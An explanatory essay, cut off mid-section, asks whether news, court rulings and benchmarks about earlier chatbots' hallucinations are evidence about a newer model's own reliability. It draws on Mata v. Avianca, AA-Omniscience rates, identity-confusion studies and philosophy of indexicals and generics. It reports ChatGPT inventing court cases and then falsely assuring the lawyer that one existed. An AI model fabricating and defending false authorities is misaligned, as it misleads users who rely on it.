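# Reports of earlier chatbots' errors as evidence about a new language model

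## What a new model reads about earlier chatbots' mistakes

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, and some of that text is about language models. News stories, court orders, research papers and help pages describe how chatbots have invented facts and warn people to check what AI tells them. Any particular system these texts report on is older than the model learning from them.

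Suppose someone asks a newly released model how long an injured airline passenger has to sue under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers accidents on international flights. The model correctly answers two years, then adds that AI systems often invent legal rules and cases, so the passenger should look the matter up. This is decent advice, but it includes a claim about how often systems like this one make mistakes. The source of that claim isn't obvious, since nobody has shown the model a tally of its own answers. It may well have picked up the belief from reports that a chatbot of early 2023 made serious errors about the same treaty.

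### How the reports get in

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the piece that actually follows. If the collection holds thousands of sentences in which chatbots make things up, the model learns to continue sentences about chatbots that way. The later stages, called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant through example dialogues, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The training cutoff is the date after which no text enters the pretraining collection; vendors usually publish it as the "knowledge cutoff".

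Hallucination is the usual word for the fault these reports describe, in which a model fluently presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates, made-up quotes and references to sources that don't exist among its examples.

Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence about chatbots as describing the model being trained. Experiments are needed to find out whether models come to treat such sentences as descriptions of themselves anyway, and how much of this text the training data contains.

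### Failures, measurements and warnings

The relevant text comes in roughly three kinds: reports of particular failures, research measurements of named models, and stock warnings.

The best-known report of a chatbot's errors comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had never used ChatGPT before and thought it was a kind of super search engine. The judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), reconstructed the exchange from the chat history in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first asked for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and the chatbot's answer cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and the chatbot, in Castel's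 words, "complied by making them up".

Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number from one unrelated case and a page reference from another, and it cited other invented decisions. Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was in both Westlaw and LexisNexis, the big legal databases. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely for standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

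Schwartz testified that he had believed the site "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". A warning would have helped him a lot, and the story has presumably been of some help to later lawyers. But it is narrow evidence about AI, because it concerns one product in early 2023 that could not look cases up, and a user who kept asking it for authorities that supported a losing argument. In his findings, Castel calls the system ChatGPT and gives no model version.

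Reports like it have multiplied. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a trade-news article, cites a public legal tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year before. The count is not a rate, so it rises when more lawyers use chatbots or more judges check citations, and it could climb steeply even if each new model fabricates fewer citations than the last. Courts handling the newer cases keep citing *Mata*, so new text about a chatbot from early 2023 is still appearing.

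Researchers do report errors as a share of a known total, and they name the model they tested. A much-cited example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, the commentator karozieminski relayed its hallucination rates for three leading models of spring 2026: 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

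This hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 34 wrongly and declines 6 has a hallucination rate of 34 out of 40, or 85%, although only about a third of its responses are false. A model can therefore score well on factual recall and still do poorly on this measure. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter item on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ranked that model first among those tested for factual recall and fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. Headlines tend to leave out the definition, which makes an "86% hallucination rate" sound much worse than what the test found.

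Stock warnings about chatbots' errors are generic statements, meaning claims about a kind of thing with no stated quantity. They don't name a task either, and a reader can't tell when they have gone out of date. In *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison quoted the warning on every page of ChatGPT: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He thought it clearly inadequate, and he had the lawyer's case in mind. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a legal study that discusses defamation by chatbots, predicted that such warnings would persist "long after errors are reduced to fractions of a percentage". OpenAI's help page still includes the line "Please check important information".

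In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results. Kelley and colleagues write that all current generative models make mistakes, which is true but would also be true of a model that erred once in a million answers. There is a lag here too, since the 2026 paper records what people thought of the chatbots they had encountered by May 2025.

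### Why the model's own record is missing

No document in a pretraining collection can contain an error rate for the finished model. To measure how often a model errs, someone has to put questions to it. The finished model exists only once pretraining and post-training are over, and the collection closed before pretraining ended. So every document in it is older than the first test of the finished model. A document might contain a forecast about future models, or a remark about AI in general that happens to fit. It can't contain a measurement. Text about predecessors, the earlier systems whose errors people have already described, fills the gap. (Post-training happens later and could carry newer information, as could a search tool, but a developer would have to arrange for that.)

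Claude Opus 4.7, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of April 2026, according to Anthropic. The 36% rate comes from a test of the finished model, so it could not have been in the model's pretraining data. By the January cutoff, people had already been writing about *Mata* for nearly three years.

Much the same is true of newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from vendors' own pages. Anthropic's report on its tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, the *System Card* (2026), is dated 24 July 2026, after Fable 5.2's cutoff. Fable 5.2 therefore could not have learned from pretraining how Opus 5 did in those tests, let alone how it would do itself. Its pretraining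 data could have included the GPT-5.5 figures from the spring.

Some of the first published evidence about Fable 5.2's own errors came with its system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the card, quotes an assessment of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Experts who had worked with it on hard biology tasks found that it overrated how new its ideas were and cited literature of only shallow relevance. Nobody could infer these specific weaknesses from the general claim that "AI makes mistakes".

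Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, another model of autumn 2026, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a revised version of AA-Omniscience, which Voss reports was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Within about a week of the model's first restricted release, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported its overall score on the test as 54 on a scale from -100 to +100, the best of any model. Because the test was revised, the 4.2% isn't directly comparable with the spring figures. Still, a model that resembled Carbon but took 86%, or even 36%, as its own hallucination rate would be badly wrong about how often it bluffs.

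Old reports of errors can make a new model look better or worse than it is. Newer models are often better, and Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to give shorter and less flattering answers, and the updated version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. A reader who judged it by the early-October results would therefore be too confident in its accuracy. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), which reported the change, notes that OpenAI published those error rates only in a chart, with no figures in the text. A later model that learned from the text alone would learn that errors had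 increased, but not by how much.

A model's training text may also lean towards earlier years than its cutoff suggests. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the scores suddenly fell. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had two such falls. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that an early round of pretraining was followed by smaller additions of text. Another possible explanation is that people keep writing about an event for years, so older events have more coverage. The questions covered general news, so applying the result to text about AI is a guess, but if it holds, what a model learns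 about AI will lean towards systems from well before its cutoff.

In the same tests, Pęzik and colleagues found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B ran to September 2023, although OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024. When asked directly, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. They suggest overcautious post-training or poor self-assessment as the cause. Early versions of ChatGPT also gave September 2021 as their own cutoff, so text about a predecessor is another possible explanation.

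### The pilot and the altimeter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) opens with philosophers' standard case of this kind of doubt. Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she does, and the readings support that conclusion to a degree of 0.99. Then she checks her altitude, which puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get it right only 50% of the time.

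The gauges and maps are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. The altitude reading is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether her reasoning about the fuel is reliable, not on how much is in the tank. If she gives it full weight, her confidence should fall from 0.99 to about 0.5, though philosophers disagree about whether she should give it any weight.

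In the treaty question, what the model has learned about the Montreal Convention is first-order evidence for "two years". The thought that AI systems often invent legal rules is higher-order evidence. That thought could just as easily follow a wrong answer, or an answer about something else, which is part of why it can follow a correct one.

The force of this kind of evidence depends on who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher David Christensen with observing that Aisha's altitude gives her a reason for doubt, but gives none to someone studying the same charts and dials from the ground. The 50% error rate clearly applies to Aisha, because her altimeter shows her plane's height and the figure comes from pilots at that height doing the same kind of calculation. It would be less clear what to conclude if she were flying a newer plane, didn't know how well its cabin held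 pressure, and had only an accurate report that pilots of an older type got their fuel calculations wrong half the time. The new cabin might leak as badly as the old one did, or hardly at all.

A new model that doubts its answer because of what it has read about chatbots is in roughly that position. It is unclear whether the model is relying on information about a different system, and how it could ever get information about itself.

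## When a text about AI is evidence about its reader

The model that answered the treaty question correctly and then cast doubt on its answer had never seen a tally of its own errors. To get from stories about chatbots to a doubt about this particular answer, it would need an argument something like this:

1. Writers report that system S, or AI in general, often gets questions of a certain kind wrong.
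2. I am S, or I belong to that general kind.
3. Members of the kind err at similar rates.
4. So my answer to this question is probably unreliable.

A model may add the doubt without going through these steps, perhaps because its post-training rewarded cautious endings to legal answers. But the doubt deserves weight only if some argument like this one is sound, so it is worth checking where this one is weak.

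The "or" in the first two premises allows two readings of S. If S is the ChatGPT of early 2023, premise 1 is well supported, since Judge Castel had the chat history, but premise 2 is false of any model released since. If S is AI in general, premise 2 is safe, because a language model can hardly be wrong about being an AI, but premise 1 then says only something like "AI makes mistakes", which contains no error rate. Combining the court's findings about ChatGPT with the observation that the reader is also an AI gives S a different meaning in each premise, and the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 3.

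### The shopper and the amnesiac

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter, and Perry eventually realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe that he was that shopper.

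Perry argues that no description of the shopper can replace the word "I" here. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. He imagines seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the counter and not recognising himself. He could point at the reflection, correctly say "he is making a mess", and still push his cart faster to catch up.

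Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could agree on which of its sentences are true and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside. Similarly, two models could learn the hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from the same pretraining documents without either model learning from those documents which system it is.

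Time causes the same problem. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years still holding his old beliefs, including that he is a young man. "Current chatbots often invent court cases" was reasonable to write in 2023. A model that repeats the same sentence in late 2026 is making a claim about different chatbots, and the 2023 evidence doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) discusses another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is. Lewis explains this by arguing that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone else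 in that world has the property too, so Lingens can't work out which inhabitant he is from beliefs of this sort, however many he has. To know that he is Lingens, he has to ascribe to himself a property that only one inhabitant has.

Lewis gives an extreme version of this, in which two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows whether he is the one who throws down manna from the tallest mountain or the one who throws down thunderbolts from the coldest. Lingens is better off, because he can look around. If the books convince him that exactly one person is in a spot that looks like the one he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, he can conclude that he is Lingens.

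Some philosophers think Perry and Lewis made too much of this. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote in 2013 that they wanted to show "that the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes that line and sides with Perry. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant. Premise 2 doesn't depend on who is right. Even if "I" works like any other name, a reader needs to know that two names refer to the same thing before it can apply a fact about GPT-5 to itself.

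### Models that name the wrong maker

A model can't find out who it is by looking around, but post-training can teach it a name. A company can also put the name in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. Models that learn their name from neither source often get their identity wrong.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of what they call identity confusion, which they found in 7 of the 27 models they examined. They also collected cases from the press and from users. When a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and stuck to that answer when the user switched to English. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had made it, and some people suspected that it was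 ChatGPT under a new name. iFlytek blamed overlapping training data.

To test the suspicion of copying, Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs. Versions of one model tend to produce similar outputs, but the confused models' outputs differed markedly from those of the systems they claimed to be, so they attributed the confusion to hallucination. This is good evidence against simple relabelling, but weaker evidence against a company having trained its model partly on ChatGPT's answers, which could teach a model to write "I am ChatGPT" while leaving it different in most other ways. Whether the cause is hallucination or such training, the wrong name would come from text by or about another system, and reports of that system's errors can reach a model the same way.

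Newer models still misidentify themselves. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, "What model are you?" and collected ten answers from each. Of the 250 answers, 8.0% gave the exact model, 12.8% gave the right generation or series, and 43.6% gave only the maker or the family. The rest were wrong, with 10.4% naming a different model from the same maker and 25.2% naming another company's model. All the exact answers came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3, which each identified themselves correctly all ten times.

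Consistency doesn't help to spot the errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in all ten answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten. If Claude Sonnet 5 acted on that answer, it would take Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 5 hallucinates less than Sonnet 4.6 to be about a competitor's model, much as Lingens reads his own biography without knowing it is his. It would also take test results for GPT-5 as its own. Someone who relied on a model's answer alone to look up its measured error rate would have found the right entry only 8% of the time.

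These figures may not apply to consumer apps, which usually have a system prompt that names the model, because Yan and colleagues used the programming interfaces meant for developers. They also assumed that each interface served the model named in the request. If it served a different one, a correct answer would have been counted as wrong. A wrong answer to "What model are you?" also may not affect anything else the model does, since it could be a stock reply that plays no part in its other reasoning.

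Some evidence suggests that a name's influence does spread further. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used a word-association task in which a model is given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and writes one of them after each word on a list. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with pleasant words and its rival's with unpleasant ones on at least 90% of the items. Through the programming interface, the preference vanished, with the share of such pairings close to half. The researchers suspected that this was because the model no longer had a line identifying it. When asked through that interface "Which version of Claude are you?", GPT-4o readily replied that it was Claude 2.0.

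They then told the models their names themselves, sometimes falsely, and added a list of pronouns to see which name each model would pair with "I" and "me". When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o sorted 98% of the items as a model that identified as GPT rather than Gemini would. When told it was Gemini, it did so for 6%. Its tendency to pair pleasant words with GPT also shifted to Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less in one comparison. When it was falsely told it was GPT, the share of items it sorted as a model identifying as Gemini would fell from 81% to 44%, roughly what guessing would produce. When told it was Claude, it switched almost completely to sorting as Claude would.

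Lehr and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning a name could explain this. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" also contains the name, but it often strengthened the preference for the rival. In case the models were only playing a role, the researchers also told them to be neutral, and Gemini's bias stayed the same. So one line of text can determine which system a model associates with "me", at least in these models from 2024 and early 2025. The experiment did not measure confidence. Researchers could tell a model that it is the ChatGPT of early 2023, ask it ordinary legal questions, and see whether it rates its answers as less likely to be right, even though the model itself is unchanged.

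### What "I" could pick out

Even if a model knew its name, that would not settle premise 2, because the word "I" could refer to several things. For example, the free version of ChatGPT in November 2026 produces its answers from its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusted. If "I" means those weights, only tests of exactly those weights are about the reader, and no pretraining collection can contain such tests.

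"I" might instead mean the version OpenAI offers, which is the weights plus a system prompt and any tools. The same weights can do well with a search tool and badly without one. The ChatGPT that Schwartz used couldn't look cases up, so even a perfect measurement of its weights would be weak evidence of how they would have done with access to a legal database. On this reading, a text is about the reader if it describes the same weights in much the same set-up.

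On a wider reading, "I" refers to the model family, meaning the line of models that a company sells under one name. The error rates of GPT-5.6 Luna are then about the reader in roughly the way that school reports are about an adult. On the widest reading, "I" refers to the assistant character, the helpful "ChatGPT" that post-training teaches each new set of weights to write as. Castel's findings name only "ChatGPT", so on this reading they are about the reader, and premise 2 is true.

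If "ChatGPT" covers everything that has had that name since 2022, thousands of texts count as being about the reader, though they may have little to do with the answer at hand. Premise 3 then requires the ChatGPT of early 2023 and the ChatGPT of November 2026 to err at similar rates, which is the point in dispute. A narrower "I" makes premise 3 easy to defend but leaves almost no texts about the reader, so choosing what "I" means can't rescue the argument.

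The narrow reading is the place to start for questions about error rates, because errors come from whatever produced the answer. Renaming a model doesn't change its errors, but changing its weights or tools under the same name may, as the October update to GPT-6 Luna showed. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets a similar standard for first-person reports, which count as evidence about a system only if their "I" refers to the system producing them.

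The assistant's character still matters, though. Whether an assistant guesses or admits that it doesn't know depends partly on the manner it was trained to have, and a company may train successive models to have the same manner. A report that ChatGPT guesses when it doesn't have an answer might therefore stay true for longer than a report that it lacks information about a particular treaty.

### What "AI makes mistakes" claims

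When the argument is about AI in general, premise 1 is usually a generic statement, and its truth depends only loosely on the percentage of cases that fit it. "Books are paperbacks" sounds wrong even though most books are, while "Sharks attack bathers" sounds fine even though very few sharks do. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains the shark example by saying that people generalise from a few cases when a property is striking, especially if it is dangerous. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, a registered report of 2026, gives the usual rationale, which is that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than needlessly avoiding something harmless.

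A chatbot that invents a court case and gets a lawyer fined is striking in this sense, unlike one that gets a time limit right. So "AI invents court cases" could sound true even if it happened quite rarely. The strength of this effect is uncertain. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments and found that danger makes people more willing to accept a generic, but that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. When they surveyed people about standard examples from the linguistic literature, people also seemed to endorse some of them less than expected.

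Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, ran four experiments with generics about made-up kinds, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. When told what share of lorches had purple feathers, many people accepted the sentence as true over a wide range of shares, including 10% and 30%. But people who were given the sentence and asked how many lorches it applied to took it to mean nearly all of them.

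A reader can therefore take a sentence to claim more than its writer meant. Somebody who knows that 10% of lorches have purple feathers can write "Lorches have purple feathers" in good faith, and a reader will conclude that close to 100% do. If "AI invents citations" works the same way, then even when the error rate is modest, readers could come to believe that AI does it nearly every time, though nobody wrote anything false.

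That "if" covers two steps that Cimpian and colleagues did not test. Their percentages are shares of a kind's members, and each lorch either has purple feathers or doesn't. A reader who takes "AI makes mistakes" to be true of nearly all AI systems is right. The reader exaggerates only by also supposing that each system is wrong on most or nearly all occasions. Even among human readers, the finding may not hold for every sort of kind. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) noted in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that little was known about whether it held for social groups.

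The other step, from people to language models, is a hypothesis. It has some support, since models learn how generics work from text by people who use them this way. But models also read plenty of measured rates, and a model might treat "AI makes mistakes" as a vague remark. The closest evidence comes from *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific conclusions. Overall, participants took generics to apply more widely than past-tense claims, yet found the past-tense claims more credible. The subtitle describes the three groups' interpretations as "misaligned", which is a reason not to assume that models read generics as people do. One could test this by running the lorch experiment on a model, with an invented chatbot in place of the bird. The experimenter would tell the model only that "Veltrin makes mistakes"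 and ask what share of Veltrin's answers are wrong.

Tense matters in text about chatbots. "ChatGPT invented six decisions in 2023" stays true and isn't about later systems, while "ChatGPT invents decisions" can lead readers to apply it to whatever system has that name now.

A generic can also depend on a comparison that it leaves out. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes to measure how assertable "Gs are f" is by subtracting the probability of f among the alternatives to G from its probability among Gs. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of legal questions wrong. "Chatbots get the law wrong" scores 0.09 if the alternative is lawyers who look the rule up and err 1% of the time, but zero if the alternative is lawyers who answer from memory and also err 10% of the time. Schwartz took ChatGPT for a search engine, which would have returned cases that exist, so "it makes cases up" was very informative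 by that comparison. A model that reads the sentence without the comparison can't work out an error rate from it.

### What a stock warning is worth

There is a standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should move a reader who is choosing between two possibilities. Suppose that a new version of a chatbot is either poor, getting 20% of legal questions wrong, or good, getting 2% wrong, and that the reader thinks these equally likely. The odds change by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

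odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | poor version) ÷ P(warning | good version)

P(warning | poor version) is the probability that the company would attach the warning if the version were poor. If the company attaches the warning to every version whatever its error rate, both probabilities are 1. Their ratio is then 1, so the odds stay even and the reader can't use the warning to tell which version this is.

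If a poor version of a model gets a legal question wrong with probability 0.20 and a good version with probability 0.02, a single wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that the version is poor from 50% to 91%. A thousand copies of the stock warning leave that probability at 50%, because each copy is as likely to appear if the version is good as if it is poor, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. In pretraining, though, the copies could well affect what a model writes about itself, even though they are not evidence about that model.

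The idea that companies attach warnings regardless of error rates is partly guesswork, but it fits OpenAI's help page, which still asks readers to check important information after years of new versions. The result would hold approximately even if warnings depended slightly on error rates. If a company dropped the warning from one good version in ten and never from a poor one, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and the chance that a version with the warning was poor would rise from 50% to about 53%. On the same assumptions, a missing warning would be much more informative, because only good versions would lose it.

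The warning is true, since the new version does make mistakes. It can be evidence against the idea that the system never errs, provided that the company would have left it off an infallible product. Schwartz would have learned something from it. A reader who already expects some errors learns very little, and the warning doesn't change how likely an error rate of 20% is relative to one of 2%.

The warning can also be good advice without being good evidence about the error rate. An error rate of 2% is enough to justify checking a citation before filing it in court. But the warning's premise is "I can be wrong", whereas the conclusion in step 4 was "my answer is probably unreliable". If a version gets 2% of legal questions wrong, the premise is true, but the conclusion is false for nearly all its legal answers.

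Reports of particular failures have a milder form of the same problem. A system that gets one in ten thousand legal questions wrong will still give people about a hundred wrong answers to report for every million questions, so the existence of such reports hardly helps distinguish a good system from a poor one. Measured rates are better evidence about the system tested, because the 86% for GPT-5.5 would have been lower if it had bluffed less. They are evidence about a later model only to the extent that it is likely to make the same kinds of errors as the tested system, which is what premise 3 asserts.

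## How much a predecessor's error rate should count

Judging premise 3, that members of a kind err at similar rates, requires specifying the kind, and a single answer from a language model belongs to many kinds.

The answer "two years" that the model gave the airline passenger came from one version of one developer's chatbot, possibly with a search tool switched on, and concerned a legal time limit. Suppose chatbots in general get 15% of legal questions wrong, this developer's models 10%, this version 6%, and this version with search 2%, while chatbots in general get only 1% of questions about well-known treaty deadlines wrong. All five figures could be correct at once, and each could be used as the probability that this answer is wrong.

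Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of systems and tasks whose error rate someone uses to estimate the chance of error in one case. Many philosophers think the problem is fatal to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the rival views also face it, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is somebody's degree of confidence. A subjectivist still has to decide which of the five figures to base that confidence on.

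Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance of error is 15% given that a chatbot wrote the answer and 2% given that this version wrote it with search, and the two figures don't conflict. He concedes that this doesn't settle which condition to use when someone has to rely on a single answer.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This often works, but classes such as "this version with search" and "questions about treaty deadlines" overlap without either containing the other, and there may be no figures for the overlap. Narrow classes also contain few cases. For a model released this morning, the class "this version" may contain no published tests, in which case the narrowest usable class includes its predecessors.

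*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who predicts a great many cases can use statistical tools to reduce the problem efficiently, although those tools can't solve it for an individual case. A company that logs millions of answers could therefore benefit from them, but they can't solve the problem for the passenger, who has only one answer.

Even one unchanged version of a chatbot has no single error rate. Drawing on the older field of software reliability, Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability has to specify the users and the conditions of use. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer incorrectly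 about 13% of the time, compared with about 41% for a user with the opposite mix.

### Successive versions on the same test

If premise 3 held for the successive versions of a product, their rates on one test should stay close together. OpenAI's system card for its models o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, was an early sign that they might not. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the older model o1 had a hallucination rate of 16%, o3 had 33% and o4-mini had 48%. OpenAI's explanation for o3 was that it made more claims overall, so it made more correct ones as well as more false ones. (o4-mini is a smaller model, so the fairer comparison is between o1 and o3.)

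The more recent figures below come from the first edition of AA-Omniscience, a test whose hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) published the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 and said that the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 28%. The news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, and bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The last two OpenAI figures come from a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the last Google figure is the one karozieminski relayed.

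| Developer | Hallucination rates, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: above 84%; GPT-5.5: 86%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 48%; Opus 4.5: 58%; Opus 4.7: 36% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: above 84%; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 88%; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% |

Five of the steps have exact figures for both models. The error rate fell in three of them, by 22, 38 and 41 points, and rose in two, by 10 points from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and by 6 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who judged Sol by GPT-5.5's record would therefore have trusted it slightly too much, and someone who judged Astra by Sol's record would have expected nearly twice its actual error rate. Part of the 6-point rise may come from the difference in reasoning effort, which was set to "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "max" for Sol in the tests.

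The OpenAI row gives some support to the idea that a trained manner of answering can persist from one version to the next. The rate stayed above 84% from GPT-5 to Sol, but it then fell to 51% in one step, a drop that could not have been predicted from the earlier figures.

Later results come from the revised test, so they can't extend the table. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, and that most models' overall scores fell for that reason alone. It lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. This casts doubt on the 4.2% that Voss's article reported for Carbon. Voss may have confused two models with similar names or used a result from another setting.

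### Wrong answers and refusals

A model's hallucination rate can change because it gets more questions right or because it declines to answer more often. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%, meaning that 86% of its remaining responses were wrong answers. About 37% of all its responses were therefore wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right and had a hallucination rate of 58%, so about 33% of its responses were wrong. The models' shares of wrong responses differ by only about 4 points, despite a 28-point difference in their hallucination rates.

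Two models with equal knowledge can also have very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test in which models describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer nearly a third of them and Gemma hardly any. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions and GPT-oss-20B 55.9%, which keeps errors low but doesn't help the person asking much.

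A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The most accurate model at the time was Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% of its answers correct.

Developers' own tests show the same thing between versions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic graded answers on four tests of factual recall as correct, uncertain or incorrect. On every test, Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of incorrect answers of the six models compared, mainly because it abstained when uncertain. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was higher than Opus 4.7's on two tests and lower on two, but the differences were not statistically significant.

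An old error rate depends on both the predecessor's knowledge and how often it guessed when it lacked an answer. A developer can change the guessing rate quite quickly through post-training, so a reader who has separate figures for the two might reasonably give the knowledge figure more weight when estimating the new model's error rate.

### The discounted record

Statisticians have a formula for giving an old record partial weight. Suppose the predecessor got 300 of 1,000 test questions wrong (30%), and the new version got 5 of 50 questions of the same kind wrong (10%). The new version's rate is the relevant one, but 50 questions is a small test.

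The calculation begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible error rate is before any testing. A Beta distribution is a convenient choice for error rates, and it acts like a tally of imaginary earlier errors and successes. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, is the Beta distribution that acts like one error and one success. Once the real errors and successes are added to the tally, the estimated error rate is the number of errors divided by the total.

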